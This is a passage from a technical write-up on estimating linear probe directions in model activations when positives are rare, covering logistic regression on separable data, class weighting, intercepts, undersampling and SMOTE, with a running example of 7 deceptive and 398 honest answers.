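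Zhang and colleagues (2025) show that regularised LDA performs worse when the concept lies in a direction of very low variance. Strong shrinkage greatly reduces the weight of such a direction. For example, adding 0.1 to every variance turns a variance of 0.01 into 0.11 and divides that direction's weight by 11, while a direction with variance 1 loses only 9% of its weight. The best amount of shrinkage therefore depends on where the concept lies relative to the other variation, as well as on the number of examples.

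## Logistic regression with fewer examples than dimensions

Logistic regression doesn't estimate a covariance matrix, but its unpenalised fit has no finite solution when there are fewer examples than dimensions, because it can then classify the training data perfectly.

### Why the data are separable

A dataset is separable if some hyperplane has all the positives on one side and all the negatives on the other. One way to find such a hyperplane is to solve $w^\top h_i + b = 1$ for every positive $h_i$ and $w^\top h_i + b = -1$ for every negative $h_i$. With 405 activations of 4,096 coordinates, this gives 405 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so a solution exists except in rare degenerate cases. This is true even if the labels are random, so perfect training accuracy is not evidence that the model represents the concept.

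Data can also be separable when examples outnumber dimensions, and imbalance makes this more likely. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) derives the separability threshold for two spherical Gaussian classes as the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. Setting the distance between the classes to zero in the formula gives the threshold for random labels. This threshold is 2 examples per dimension for balanced classes, about 6 when positives make up 5% of the data, and about 11.5 when they make up 2%.

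Real activations are often separable too. In *RAPTOR*, a paper on logistic probes with a ridge penalty, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for separating hyperplanes in 28 layers for each of six datasets and found one in 152 of the 168 cases. Some of their solver runs didn't converge, but any run with zero training errors proves separability, so the true number is at least 152.

### The max-margin limit

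Suppose that $w$ and $b$ separate the data. Doubling both doubles every score without moving the boundary, and it lowers the loss on every example. Doubling them again lowers the loss further, so no finite $w$ and $b$ minimise it, and an optimiser without a penalty keeps lengthening $w$.

The direction of the weight vector $w$ converges even though its length keeps growing. Write $w = Ru$, where $u$ has length 1, and let $m_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the boundary. When $R$ is large, the loss on that example is approximately $e^{-Rm_i}$. For two examples at distances 1.0 and 1.1, the closer one has 7 times the loss of the other at $R = 20$ and about 500 million times at $R = 200$. As $R$ grows, the nearest examples account for almost all of the loss, so the best direction is the one that puts them as far from the boundary as possible. This is the max-margin direction, which a support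 vector machine (SVM) computes directly.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, on separable data, logistic regression with a ridge penalty converges to this direction as the penalty shrinks to zero, provided the intercept is not penalized. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) report that gradient descent without a penalty has a similar limit.

Class weights have no effect on the limit. Multiplying an example's loss by $c$ gives

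$$c\,e^{-Rm_i} = e^{-R\left(m_i - \frac{\log c}{R}\right)}$$

which is the same as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\log c / R$. To balance 7 positives against 398 negatives, each positive needs a weight of 57, and $\log 57 = 4.04$. As $R$ grows, the shift of $4.04/R$ disappears. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simpler argument for whole-number weights. A weight of 57 is equivalent to 57 copies of the same point, and copies don't change which hyperplane is farthest from the nearest point.

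Byrd and Lipton observed this effect in experiments in 2019, before Xu and colleagues explained it. In both linear models and neural networks, class weights mattered less as training continued after the model had separated the classes.

### How a ridge penalty changes the direction

Most probes do have a penalty. Suppose that the loss is a weighted sum over examples plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, with class weights $c_1$ and $c_0$ and a free intercept. Let $p_i$ be the fitted probability that example $i$ is positive. Define its pull as $a_i = c_1(1-p_i)$ for a positive and $a_i = c_0\,p_i$ for a negative. Setting the derivatives with respect to $w$ and $b$ to zero gives

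$$\lambda w = \sum_{\text{positives}} a_i h_i - \sum_{\text{negatives}} a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_{\text{positives}} a_i = \sum_{\text{negatives}} a_i$$

The two classes have the same total pull on $w$, so $w$ is parallel to a weighted average of the positives minus a weighted average of the negatives. A class weight multiplies every pull in its class by the same factor, which cancels from that class's average. The class weight can therefore change the direction of $w$ only indirectly, by changing the fitted probabilities and so the relative pulls of examples within a class.

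When the penalty is very strong, $w$ is close to zero and every example has nearly the same fitted probability, $p = c_1n_1/(c_1n_1+c_0n_0)$. All the examples in a class then have equal pulls, and the weighted averages become ordinary averages:

$$\lambda w \to \frac{c_1n_1\,c_0n_0}{c_1n_1+c_0n_0}\,(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0)$$

When the penalty is very strong, the class weights affect the length of $w$ but not its direction, which is that of the mean difference. As the penalty vanishes, only the examples nearest the boundary keep an appreciable share of the influence on $w$, and its direction approaches the max-margin direction, which doesn't depend on the class weights either. Class weights can therefore change the direction only at intermediate penalties.

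A dataset of three points shows the whole range. It has one positive at (0, 2) and two negatives at (0, 0) and (2, −2). The max-margin direction is vertical because the negative at (0, 0) is the nearest. The mean difference, (−1, 3), is 18.4 degrees from vertical. The table gives the angle of the logistic direction from vertical:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Equal weights | Positive weighted 10 times |
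|---|---|---|
| very large | 18.4° | 18.4° |
| 10 | 16.6° | 16.4° |
| 1 | 8.4° | 5.3° |
| 0.1 | 0.8° | 0.2° |
| approaching 0 | 0° | 0° |

Part of the turn at $\lambda = 1$ occurs because a tenfold weight on the positive increases the total loss relative to the penalty, which has much the same effect as weakening the penalty.

Tuning can't remove the sampling error in the positive average, because every penalty and class weight still averages the same few positives.

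### Early stopping

Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect to a ridge penalty. If training starts from $w = 0$ and $b = 0$, every fitted probability is one half, and the first step moves $w$ along

$$c_1n_1\hat\mu_1 - c_0n_0\hat\mu_0$$

With balanced weights, $c_1n_1 = c_0n_0$, the initial direction is the difference between the class means. With equal weights and 57 negatives per positive, the negative mean is weighted 57 times as heavily as the positive mean. Class weights can therefore have a large effect at the start of training, even though they don't affect the final direction.

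The learned direction converges slowly to the max-margin direction. Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the two after $t$ steps by a quantity proportional to $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound. The bound's constant factor depends on the class weights and is smaller when the examples nearest the boundary have the largest weights. Probes trained for a practical number of steps may therefore still depend on the class weights, although the limit doesn't.

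### Why the intercept matters

The argument about strong penalties relies on a free intercept. Without one, unequal class counts can rotate the estimated direction by a large angle. This effect is simple to calculate when activations are nearly perpendicular to each other, as independent random vectors in thousands of dimensions are.

Suppose that every training activation has squared length $D$ and is exactly perpendicular to the others. Write the max-margin vector as the sum of the positives, each multiplied by $a_1$, minus the sum of the negatives, each multiplied by $a_0$. A positive then scores $Da_1 + b$ and a negative $-Da_0 + b$. In this symmetrical situation every example lies exactly on the margin, so the scores are 1 and −1:

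$$a_1 = \frac{1-b}{D}, \qquad a_0 = \frac{1+b}{D}$$

With a free intercept, the total pulls must be equal, $n_1a_1 = n_0a_0$. This gives $b = (n_1-n_0)/n$, where $n = n_1 + n_0$, and

$$w = \frac{2n_1n_0}{nD}\,(\hat\mu_1-\hat\mu_0)$$

In this idealised geometry, the max-margin direction is the mean difference. The same symmetry gives every example in a class equal pull at any penalty and class weight, so the logistic regression direction is always the mean difference too. Class weights can change it only to the extent that the activations depart from this geometry, for example by varying much more in some directions than in others.

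Without an intercept, $b = 0$ and every example has the same multiplier:

$$w = \frac1D\,(n_1\hat\mu_1 - n_0\hat\mu_0)$$

Without an intercept, the majority class dominates the estimated direction, which also depends on where the origin of the activation space is. In the earlier example with 5 positives, 95 negatives, 4,096 dimensions and class means 16 apart, the mean difference has a cosine of 0.48 with the true direction. If the origin is at the true mean of the negatives, the cosine without an intercept falls to about 0.1, because most of the vector is noise from the sum of the 95 negatives.

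If the origin is exactly midway between the true class means, the cosine instead rises to 0.78. Each negative example is then as informative as a positive one, because the positive mean is the negative mean with its sign reversed. Researchers can arrange this only if they know the true midpoint in advance.

#### Centring and solvers

Centring removes the dependence on the origin. Subtract the average of all the training activations, so that $n_1\hat\mu_1 + n_0\hat\mu_0 = 0$. The formula without an intercept becomes

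$$n_1\hat\mu_1 - n_0\hat\mu_0 = 2n_1\hat\mu_1 = 2n_1(1-\pi)\,\hat\delta$$

where $\hat\delta$ is the sample mean difference. Centred activations are no longer exactly perpendicular, but solving the margin problem again for them also gives the mean difference. Centring also repairs the first step of gradient descent, which now points along the mean difference for any class weights.

Some software penalises the intercept, which can be almost as harmful as leaving it out. The liblinear solver in scikit-learn adds a constant feature and penalises its weight like any other weight. The default solver, lbfgs, does not penalise the intercept, and neither do the newton-cg, sag and saga solvers.

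If the constant feature has size $s$, it adds $s^2$ to the dot product of every pair of examples. In the perpendicular case, the max-margin intercept is then only a fraction of its free value:

$$\frac{ns^2}{D+ns^2}$$

With 100 examples, $D = 4{,}096$ and liblinear's default `intercept_scaling` of $s = 1$, the fraction is 2.4%, so the solver behaves almost as if there were no intercept. Raising $s$ to 100 brings the fraction above 99%, but centring the activations is simpler.

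A large component shared by all the activations has the same effect as a large constant feature. The component's length $L$ replaces $s$ in the formula. Uncentred data can therefore give a good direction even with a penalised intercept, but only if the shared component is large enough.

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by standardising every coordinate with the training mean and standard deviation and by leaving the intercept out of the penalty.

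### Losses that respond to class imbalance

Several researchers have changed the loss itself so that class imbalance still affects the fit after separation. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compared three kinds of adjustment by writing the loss on an example with label $y = \pm1$ and score $f$ as

$$\omega_y\log\left(1+e^{\iota_y}e^{-\Delta_y y f}\right)$$

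Here $\omega_y$ is an ordinary class weight, $\iota_y$ adds a constant inside the loss, and $\Delta_y$ multiplies the score. They proved that on separable data the first two have no effect on the limit, while the third gives an SVM with different margins for the two classes. The ratio of the positive margin to the negative one is $\Delta_-/\Delta_+$, so a smaller multiplier for the minority class gives that class a larger margin.

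One simulation compared the additive and multiplicative adjustments on 100 examples, 10% of them in the minority class, with up to 300 features. The classes became separable at about 45 features. With more features than that, the additive adjustment had the same balanced error as an ordinary SVM, while the multiplicative adjustment had a lower error, matching an SVM with unequal margins.

Their theorem has no intercept, which is essential to its relevance for directions. Lyu and colleagues studied unequal margins with a free intercept and proved that these move only the threshold. For a given direction of length 1, let the gap be the lowest positive score minus the highest negative score. If the positive margin must be $\tau$ times the negative margin $\kappa$, the gap equals $(\tau+1)\kappa$. Maximising $\kappa$ therefore means maximising the gap, and the direction that does so is the same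 for every $\tau$. The intercept then divides the gap between the classes:

$$b(\tau) = b(1) + \frac{\tau-1}{\tau+1}\,\kappa(1)$$

For a probe with a free intercept, unequal margins thus have the same effect as choosing another cut-off.

Kini and colleagues also trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, after making the largest class 100 times as common as the smallest. Ordinary class weights raised accuracy on a balanced set only from 71.9% to 72.6%. Accuracy reached 80.8% with the additive adjustment, 79.6% with the multiplicative one, and 80.8% with both. The additive adjustment would have no effect at the theoretical limit, so these results are better evidence about finite training than about that limit. Kini and colleagues tuned the adjustments on the same images they used to report accuracy. Their networks also learned new features during training, whereas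 a probe uses fixed activations.

#### Polynomial tails

The limit ignores class weights because the logistic loss falls exponentially as the score grows. Wang and colleagues replaced its tail with one that falls like $1/z^\alpha$, where $z$ is the score multiplied by the label. Doubling all the scores then divides every loss in the tail by $2^\alpha$, so the relative losses of different examples stay the same and class weights continue to matter. They proved that gradient descent without an intercept converges to the direction that minimises

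$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{(y_i\,w^\top h_i)^\alpha}$$

among the unit vectors that separate the data.

For $\alpha = 1$ and a majority $\tau$ times the size of the minority, their theory gives a minority weight of $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. The cube can be derived in the perpendicular case. If example $i$ has multiplier $a_i$ in the sum that makes up $w$, its margin is $Da_i$ and the squared length of $w$ is $D\sum a_i^2$. Minimising $\sum c_i/a_i$ at a fixed length, where $c_i$ is the weight of example $i$, gives $a_i \propto c_i^{1/3}$. A weight of $\tau^3$ therefore gives each minority example $\tau$ times the multiplier of a majority example. The multipliers then sum to the same total in both classes, so $w$ points along the difference between the class means.

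Wang and colleagues simulated 100 examples in a million dimensions. The two class means were perpendicular, and each had a squared length of about 1,030. The weight $\tau^3$ gave the lowest test error at every class ratio they tried, while the max-margin classifier had a large error. They also proved that under strong imbalance, the max-margin classifier's error on balanced test data is at least 1/8.

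These errors are for a boundary that must pass through the origin, so they don't measure the quality of the direction alone. With 5 minority examples out of 100, the perpendicular approximation gives:

| Direction | Minority error, boundary through the origin | Cosine with the true mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Max-margin | 31% | 0.22 |
| Polynomial tail, weight $\tau^3$ | 1.3% | 0.10 |

The weighting makes the classifier much better but the direction worse. The max-margin direction depends mainly on the majority mean, which can be estimated fairly well from 95 examples. In this simulation, the line from the origin to that mean is only 45 degrees from the true direction. If the cut-off could be chosen freely, the max-margin direction would separate the classes almost perfectly. The simulation therefore supports using polynomial tails to repair a classifier that has no intercept, but it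 provides no evidence that they improve a concept direction.

In neural-network experiments, Wang and colleagues found that their weighted loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy, the standard classification loss. These experiments also measured the accuracy of classifiers rather than of estimated directions.

### Why separation hurts the minority class more

A direction that separates the training examples perfectly may still do badly on new examples from the rarer class. Lyu and colleagues explain this gap between training and test accuracy by comparing the scores of training and test examples. Their model has two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and identity covariance, and the numbers of examples and dimensions grow in proportion. They use the max-margin classifier, with a free intercept and the weight vector $w$ scaled to length 1.

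On new data, the scores of each class follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The mean is $\rho\lVert\mu\rVert + b$ for positives and $-\rho\lVert\mu\rVert + b$ for negatives, where $\rho$ is the cosine between $w$ and $\mu$. Training scores follow the same distributions, except that every positive that would have scored below $\kappa$ scores exactly $\kappa$, and every negative that would have scored above $-\kappa$ scores exactly $-\kappa$. The spare dimensions make it possible to fit these examples at the margin.

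Averaged over all training examples, the squared distance that scores are pushed can be at most $(1-\rho^2)d/n$. The minority makes up a small part of this average, so each of its examples can be pushed a long way without raising the average much. The best classifier therefore places the boundary close to the minority and pushes many of its training examples. New minority examples get no such push, so many of them land on the wrong side.

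Lyu and colleagues illustrated this with 10,000 simulated examples in 4,000 dimensions, 15% of them positive, and $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1.75$. The margin cut off more than half of the minority's score distribution. Solving their equations for this setting, and for a balanced dataset of the same size, gives:

| | 15% positive | 50% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Positives pushed to the margin | 61% | 28% |
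| Negatives pushed to the margin | 18% | 28% |
| Error on new positives | 25% | 9% |
| Error on new negatives | 3% | 9% |
| Cosine with the true direction | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Class imbalance mainly harms the threshold and hardly changes the cosine or AUC. In the imbalanced case, moving the threshold to the midpoint between the two classes' average scores gives a 10% error rate in both classes, close to the balanced result.

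The choice of estimator matters more than the class ratio here. The sampling-error formula predicts a cosine of 0.89 for the mean difference in the imbalanced dataset and 0.94 in the balanced one. The max-margin direction does worse because it must fit every training label, even for examples that fall on the wrong side by chance. This comparison favours the mean difference, which is the ideal direction when the covariance is spherical.

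In a text example, Lyu and colleagues used BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters, to extract 768 features from each of 6,377 film reviews. About 128 of the reviews (2%) were negative. The training scores again looked like normal curves cut off at the margin, while the test scores overlapped. The dataset has 8.3 reviews per dimension, below the threshold of 11.5 for random labels at a 2% share. By the Gaussian theory, a hyperplane could therefore probably have separated these reviews even if their labels had been random. The example supports the predicted shape of the scores, but it doesn't measure how close the fitted direction is to a true sentiment direction.

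#### When a better threshold is enough

Lyu and colleagues also studied more extreme imbalance, with the number of examples growing faster than the number of dimensions and the positive share shrinking to zero. Their conditions simplify when written in terms of the number of positives, $n_1$:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| $d/n_1$ far below $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ | Both error rates vanish without a correction |
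| $d/n_1$ far above $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ but far below $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ | The default threshold misses nearly all positives, but a suitable one makes both error rates vanish |
| $d/n_1$ far above $\lVert\mu\rVert^4$ | Unequal margins do no better than guessing |

The number of negatives doesn't appear in these conditions. In the 4,096-dimensional example, $\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = 64$, $d/n_1 = 819$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert^4 = 4{,}096$, which corresponds to the middle row. The theorem assumes more data points than that example has, but the nearest-mean rule behaved the same way there, missing every positive until the cut-off was corrected.

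### Ridge strength and stability

Gao and colleagues tested how much the choice of penalty affects the stability of concept vectors. They compared mean differences, logistic probes with a fixed ridge penalty, and logistic probes with a penalty chosen by validation accuracy. To choose that penalty, they tried 100 values, from a hundredth of the fixed penalty to 10,000 times it, and used the strongest when several tied for the best accuracy.

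To measure stability, they removed a random 20% of the training examples, estimated the direction again, and repeated this 20 times. The score is the average absolute cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. They did this for six datasets and three models, a total of 768 layers. The accuracies below come from a larger set of six models:

| Method | Median stability | Mean accuracy over all layers |
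|---|---|---|
| Logistic, fixed penalty | 0.81 | 78.3% |
| Logistic, tuned penalty | 0.90 | 81.9% |
| Mean difference | 0.99 | 74.7% |

Tuning the penalty gave more stable directions than fixing it in 15 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. The mean difference was the most stable but the least accurate. Its accuracy depends on a threshold midway between the class averages, and that threshold may account for part of the gap in accuracy.

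Overlap between the training sets inflates the stability scores. Two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data share 80% of their examples, so two mean differences from such subsets would have a cosine of about 0.80 even if the labels were meaningless. A score of 0.99 is still good, because if the examples are independent, it implies a cosine of about 0.98 between the mean difference and the direction it would approach with unlimited data. A score of 0.81 would imply almost no signal for a mean difference, but this conversion doesn't apply to logistic regression, where each example's influence on the direction changes from one subset to another.

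Gao and colleagues explain the role of the penalty with a Gaussian model in which $w$ has a component of length $\alpha$ along the true direction and a noise component of length $\sigma$. The cosine between two fits to independent samples is about $\alpha^2/(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)$, which is the square of each fit's cosine with the true direction. The penalty changes the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\sigma$, and an intermediate penalty can give the best result.

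The classes are equally common in the model, and the experiments didn't vary the class ratio or class weights. The experiments show that the penalty matters for real activations, but not how the best penalty changes when positives are rare. Validation accuracy would then be a poor way to choose the penalty. With 7 positives in 405 examples, a validation set of 65 would contain about one positive, so the choice would depend almost entirely on how well the probe classified negatives.

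## What reweighting, resampling and synthetic examples can change in theory

Class weighting is one of several ways to make a model treat two classes as equally common. The table shows the main remedies applied to the dataset of 7 deceptive and 398 honest answers.

| Remedy | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Keep the data and the direction, and change only the intercept |
| Class weighting | Multiply the loss on each positive by 57 |
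| Random undersampling | Discard 391 randomly chosen negatives |
| Duplication | Add 391 copies of positives |
| Interpolation (SMOTE) | Add 391 points that lie between pairs of positives |
| Generated positives | Add 391 samples from a model of the positive class |
| Averaged undersampling | Undersample many times, fit a direction each time, and average the fits |

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, comes from Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*. It starts from a positive $h_i$, picks one of its $k$ nearest neighbours among the positives, $h_j$, and adds the point

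$$h_{\text{new}} = h_i + u\,(h_j - h_i)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The usual choice is $k=5$. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed 37 methods built on this rule. Each of them changes some of the same six choices, such as which positives to start from, which neighbours to use, or where to put the new point.

### Weights and copies

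Duplication is class weighting with whole-number weights, because three copies of an example have the same effect on the loss as tripling its weight.

Copying every positive the same number of times doesn't change their average or the mean difference. Software often draws the copies at random instead, which adds a little noise because some positives get more copies than others. In the earlier example with 4,096 dimensions and identity covariance, drawing 391 random copies of seven positives increases the squared error of their average by about 1.5%.

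Reweighting or duplicating examples affects the LDA direction because it changes each class's share of the pooled covariance. When both classes have equal total weight, the LDA target becomes the direction that maximizes AUC for Gaussian classes. In the two-dimensional example with 5% positives, this change in direction raises AUC slightly but lowers recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

When positives are few, reweighting also makes the covariance estimate much noisier. It gives the positives' covariance half of the total weight, but seven positives provide only six independent deviations from their mean. If the classes share a covariance matrix, the reweighted estimate is about as noisy as one from 24 deviations, compared with 403 without reweighting. Undersampling to seven examples of each class leaves 12 deviations.

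In logistic regression, class weights change the direction being estimated only if the model is misspecified. On separable data, their effect on the fitted direction vanishes as the regularization penalty goes to zero.

### When rebalancing can improve a ranking

Synthetic positives do two things at once: they give the positive class more weight, and they change what that class looks like. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, separate the two effects. Adding $\tilde n$ synthetic positives raises the positive share of the loss from $n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ to

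$$\alpha = \frac{n_1+\tilde n}{n_0+n_1+\tilde n}$$

Adding synthetic positives raises the positives' share of the loss and may also change their distribution. To separate these effects, we can define an intermediate loss in which positives have the higher share but still follow their true distribution. The change from the original loss to the intermediate loss is the weighting effect. The change from the intermediate loss to the loss with synthetic positives is the synthetic-distribution error, which is zero if the synthetic positives follow the true distribution.

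Changing the relative weight of the classes can't by itself change the best possible ranking of activations, because it shifts the true log-odds of every activation by the same amount.

#### Well-specified models

It follows that rebalancing can't improve the target ranking of a well-specified model. Any benefit must come from a less noisy estimate. Ma and colleagues bound the AUC that a fit loses compared with the best ranking. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for a model with $d$ parameters and $n$ real examples are

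$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \quad\text{without synthetic data, and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{d}{n+\tilde n}} + \frac{\tilde n}{n+\tilde n}\,\varepsilon_{\text{syn}} \quad\text{with it,}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{syn}}$ is the distance between the synthetic and true distributions of the positives. They also prove that, under some regularity conditions, no method can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate for every distribution in the model, so ordinary training already has the best rate.

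The first term of the second bound shrinks as synthetic examples accumulate, which looks promising for small datasets, but the bound assumes that the synthetic positives are independent of the real ones. Ma and colleagues suggest training the generator on some of the positives and the classifier on the rest. With seven positives, that leaves three or four for each. If the same seven are used for both, as they usually are in duplication and SMOTE, the new points add no information about the class and the bound doesn't apply.

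Without strong assumptions about the distribution, the synthetic-distribution error can also fall as slowly as $n_1^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is now the number of features. At that rate, ten times as many positives reduce it by 21% with 10 features but by only 0.06% with 4,096.

#### Misspecified models

When a model can't represent the true probabilities, its best approximation can rank activations differently at different values of $\alpha$, so rebalancing can change the fitted direction. This happens in the two-dimensional example, where no linear score matches the curved log-odds and balancing the classes rotates the logistic direction as well as the discriminant one.

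Ma and colleagues prove that rebalancing improves AUC under severe imbalance if three errors are small enough: the model's approximation error at the new share of positives, the sampling error, and the synthetic-distribution error. The proof relies on the original fit ranking badly when positives are very rare. One of its conditions rules out models that can fit all the negatives' scores into an arbitrarily narrow range. Ordinary logistic regression violates this condition, because lowering the intercept moves every probability towards zero without changing the order. Its ranking also needn't fall to chance level, since the direction in Owen's limit still has an AUC of 0.706 in the two-dimensional example.

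Under this theory, rebalancing is not guaranteed to improve logistic regression, because a linear score may be a poor approximation at every class share. For concept directions, the theory therefore establishes that rebalancing can change a misspecified fit, but not that it will improve it.

#### Simulations

Ma and colleagues ran three simulations with 10 features and 10,000 training examples, about 5% of them positive. They varied the number of added positives from zero to the number needed to balance the classes, and averaged the results over 100 datasets.

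The first simulation used well-specified models. Logistic and probit regression each performed almost the same whether they were trained on the original data, with random duplication or with SMOTE. A third model estimated the density of each class and ranked examples by the ratio of these densities. Duplication hardly affected it, but SMOTE lowered its AUC, by more as the number of synthetic points grew.

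The second simulation fitted logistic regression to four kinds of data. A linear score was exactly right for two of them and nearly right for a third. AUC barely changed with any remedy, even when the added positives came from the true distribution. With about 500 positives in 10 dimensions, there was little noise to remove. In the simplest dataset, the sampling-error formula gives a cosine of 0.996 between the mean difference and the true direction. These results are therefore weak evidence about how the remedies perform with a handful of positives in thousands of dimensions.

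In the fourth kind of data, the positives formed two clusters with different means and covariances, so no linear score fitted well. Adding positives raised AUC but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the top of the ranking. The two-dimensional example shows a similar conflict between AUC and recall at a low false-positive rate.

With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, adding positive examples greatly improved balanced accuracy on these datasets. Tuning the cut-off of the original fit worked about as well, so most of that gain came from the cut-off.

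The third simulation trained a small neural network with two hidden layers. Duplication and SMOTE raised its AUC, most with a moderate number of added positives. Tuning the threshold did not reproduce all of the improvement in balanced accuracy. But this network learned its own features and was trained with early stopping, whereas a linear probe uses fixed activations and has a single best fit for a given penalty. The result is therefore evidence about training networks on imbalanced data, not about estimating concept directions within them.

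### Undersampling and the spread of probabilities

Undersampling changes probabilities in a predictable way. If the researcher keeps each negative with probability $\beta$, an example whose true probability of being positive is $p$ has a new probability of

$$p_s = \frac{p}{p+\beta(1-p)}$$

Balancing 7 positives against 398 negatives by undersampling means keeping a fraction $\beta = 7/398$ of the negatives, which raises a probability of 1% to 36% and one of 5% to 75%. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi derive the formula for this change and its inverse in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?* The inverse adds $\log\beta = -4.04$ to the log-odds, which is equivalent to King and Zeng's intercept correction.

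They argue that the stretching of low probabilities can improve a ranking. Two examples at 1% and 5% are 4 percentage points apart before undersampling and 38 points apart afterwards. If estimation error stays about the same size, it is then less likely to reverse their order. Undersampling also increases the error, so it helps only where the stretching outweighs the extra noise. Their condition is

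$$\frac{\beta}{(p+\beta(1-p))^2} > \sqrt{\frac{\nu_s}{\nu}}$$

where $\nu$ and $\nu_s$ are the variances of the estimated probability before and after undersampling.

This argument doesn't apply to linear scores because it assumes that the error in an estimated probability has the same variance for both examples, however small their probabilities are. In logistic regression, the errors arise in the score $w^\top h+b$, which is the log-odds. Undersampling shifts all the true log-odds by the same 4.04, so the gap between two examples stays the same while the noise increases.

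In a simulation by Dal Pozzolo and colleagues with 5% positives and 1,000 training examples, balancing raised the rank correlation between estimated and true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 for the 89% of test points that met their condition. They estimated the probabilities from sample means and covariances. If they pooled the covariances, undersampling would also have changed the target, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of stretching.

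### Averaging many undersampled fits

A single undersampled fit ignores most of the negatives. Averaging many such fits uses more of them, because each fit draws a different random subset. For the mean difference, the average of the subset means converges to the mean of all the negatives, so averaged undersampling converges to the ordinary mean difference. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 7 positives and 398 negatives, averaging ten undersampled estimates raises the cosine with the true direction from 0.42 to 0.53, close to the 0.55 from using all the negatives.

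In *A replica analysis of under-bagging*, Takahashi (2024) studied the same question for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. In the model, the two classes are spherical clusters on opposite sides of the origin, and the numbers of positives, negatives and dimensions grow in proportion. Takahashi derived the formulas with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, and they agreed closely with simulations in up to 8,192 dimensions.

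When a researcher averages $K$ undersampled fits, the scores of new positives and negatives have means $b+m$ and $b-m$ and variance

$$\Delta\left(q+\frac vK\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the variance of the activations within each class, $m$ is proportional to the weight vector's component along the true direction, and $v$ measures how much the fit depends on which negatives are included. The constant $q$ is what would remain after averaging infinitely many fits.

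Takahashi writes that averaging reduces variance but doesn't improve the direction, because $m$ doesn't change with $K$. By the measure used here, however, the direction does improve. Its cosine with the true direction is

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{q+v/K}}$$

which rises with $K$. Averaging leaves the component along the true direction alone and cancels part of the noise, just as it does for the mean difference.

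Takahashi compared methods by the harmonic mean of recall and specificity (the share of negatives correctly classified). With the number of positives fixed, adding negatives improved averaged undersampling, even when the imbalance was already large. The extra negatives made no difference to single undersampling, which discards them. Averaging helped most when positives were few, negatives far outnumbered them and the clusters were well separated.

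Weighting all the data performed within about 1% of averaged undersampling when the weights and penalty were tuned. The default weights in scikit-learn, which are inversely proportional to class size, did far worse when there were few positives and many negatives. The threshold can explain much of this gap. Such data are usually separable, and class weights then barely affect the intercept. In the perpendicular geometry described earlier, the intercept approaches −1 as negatives are added, whatever the weights, and most new positives score below zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the default weights produce a bad direction.

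A test on clothing images gave similar results. Takahashi trained on 50 images of T-shirts and between 51 and 3,000 images of shirts, each with 784 pixels. The best weights for the majority class were several orders of magnitude smaller than the default weights. Finding them took 400 labelled validation images, which a researcher with only 50 positive examples would rarely have.

### Mixing undersampling and oversampling

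A researcher can also discard some negatives and duplicate positives to make up the difference. For example, keeping about 202 of the 398 negatives and counting each of the 7 positives 29 times gives nearly equal totals. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) derived the best mixture for a linear support vector machine, also with the replica method. In their analysis, the two classes share a covariance matrix, and the numbers of positives, negatives and dimensions again grow in proportion.

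In the cases tested, undersampling alone never gave the highest balanced accuracy at the classifier's learned cut-off. Duplication alone was best when the imbalance was mild, and a mixture of the two was best when it was severe. The exact optimum also depends on the amount of data, the distance between the classes and the margin that the classifier must reach.

Discarding real negatives can help, probably because similar amounts of noise in both classes improve the learned cut-off, as with the nearest-mean rule, even though the direction gets worse. A mixture would be a compromise between a well-placed cut-off and a precise direction, so it is unnecessary when the cut-off can be set separately.

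Loffredo and colleagues' results for AUC fit this explanation. AUC was fairly insensitive to class imbalance, while balanced accuracy was highest when the classes were balanced. They conclude that AUC can hide the harm done by imbalance because it doesn't depend on the intercept, but that independence is an advantage when judging a direction. AUC was highest away from the balanced point. However, they kept the number of negatives at five per dimension while varying the share of positives, so datasets with a larger share of positives also contained more examples.

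The theory predicted balanced accuracy well on three sets of images, including handwritten digits and faces. Its predictions were only roughly right when the two classes had very different covariances.

### How SMOTE changes the mean and covariance

To see what interpolation does, suppose first that the two positives in each pair are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean $\mu_1$ and covariance $\Sigma_1$. For a given $u$, the new point is a weighted average with weights $1-u$ and $u$. Its mean is still $\mu_1$, and its covariance is $\left[(1-u)^2+u^2\right]\Sigma_1$. Each square averages 1/3 when $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the covariance of the synthetic points is

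$$\tfrac23\,\Sigma_1$$

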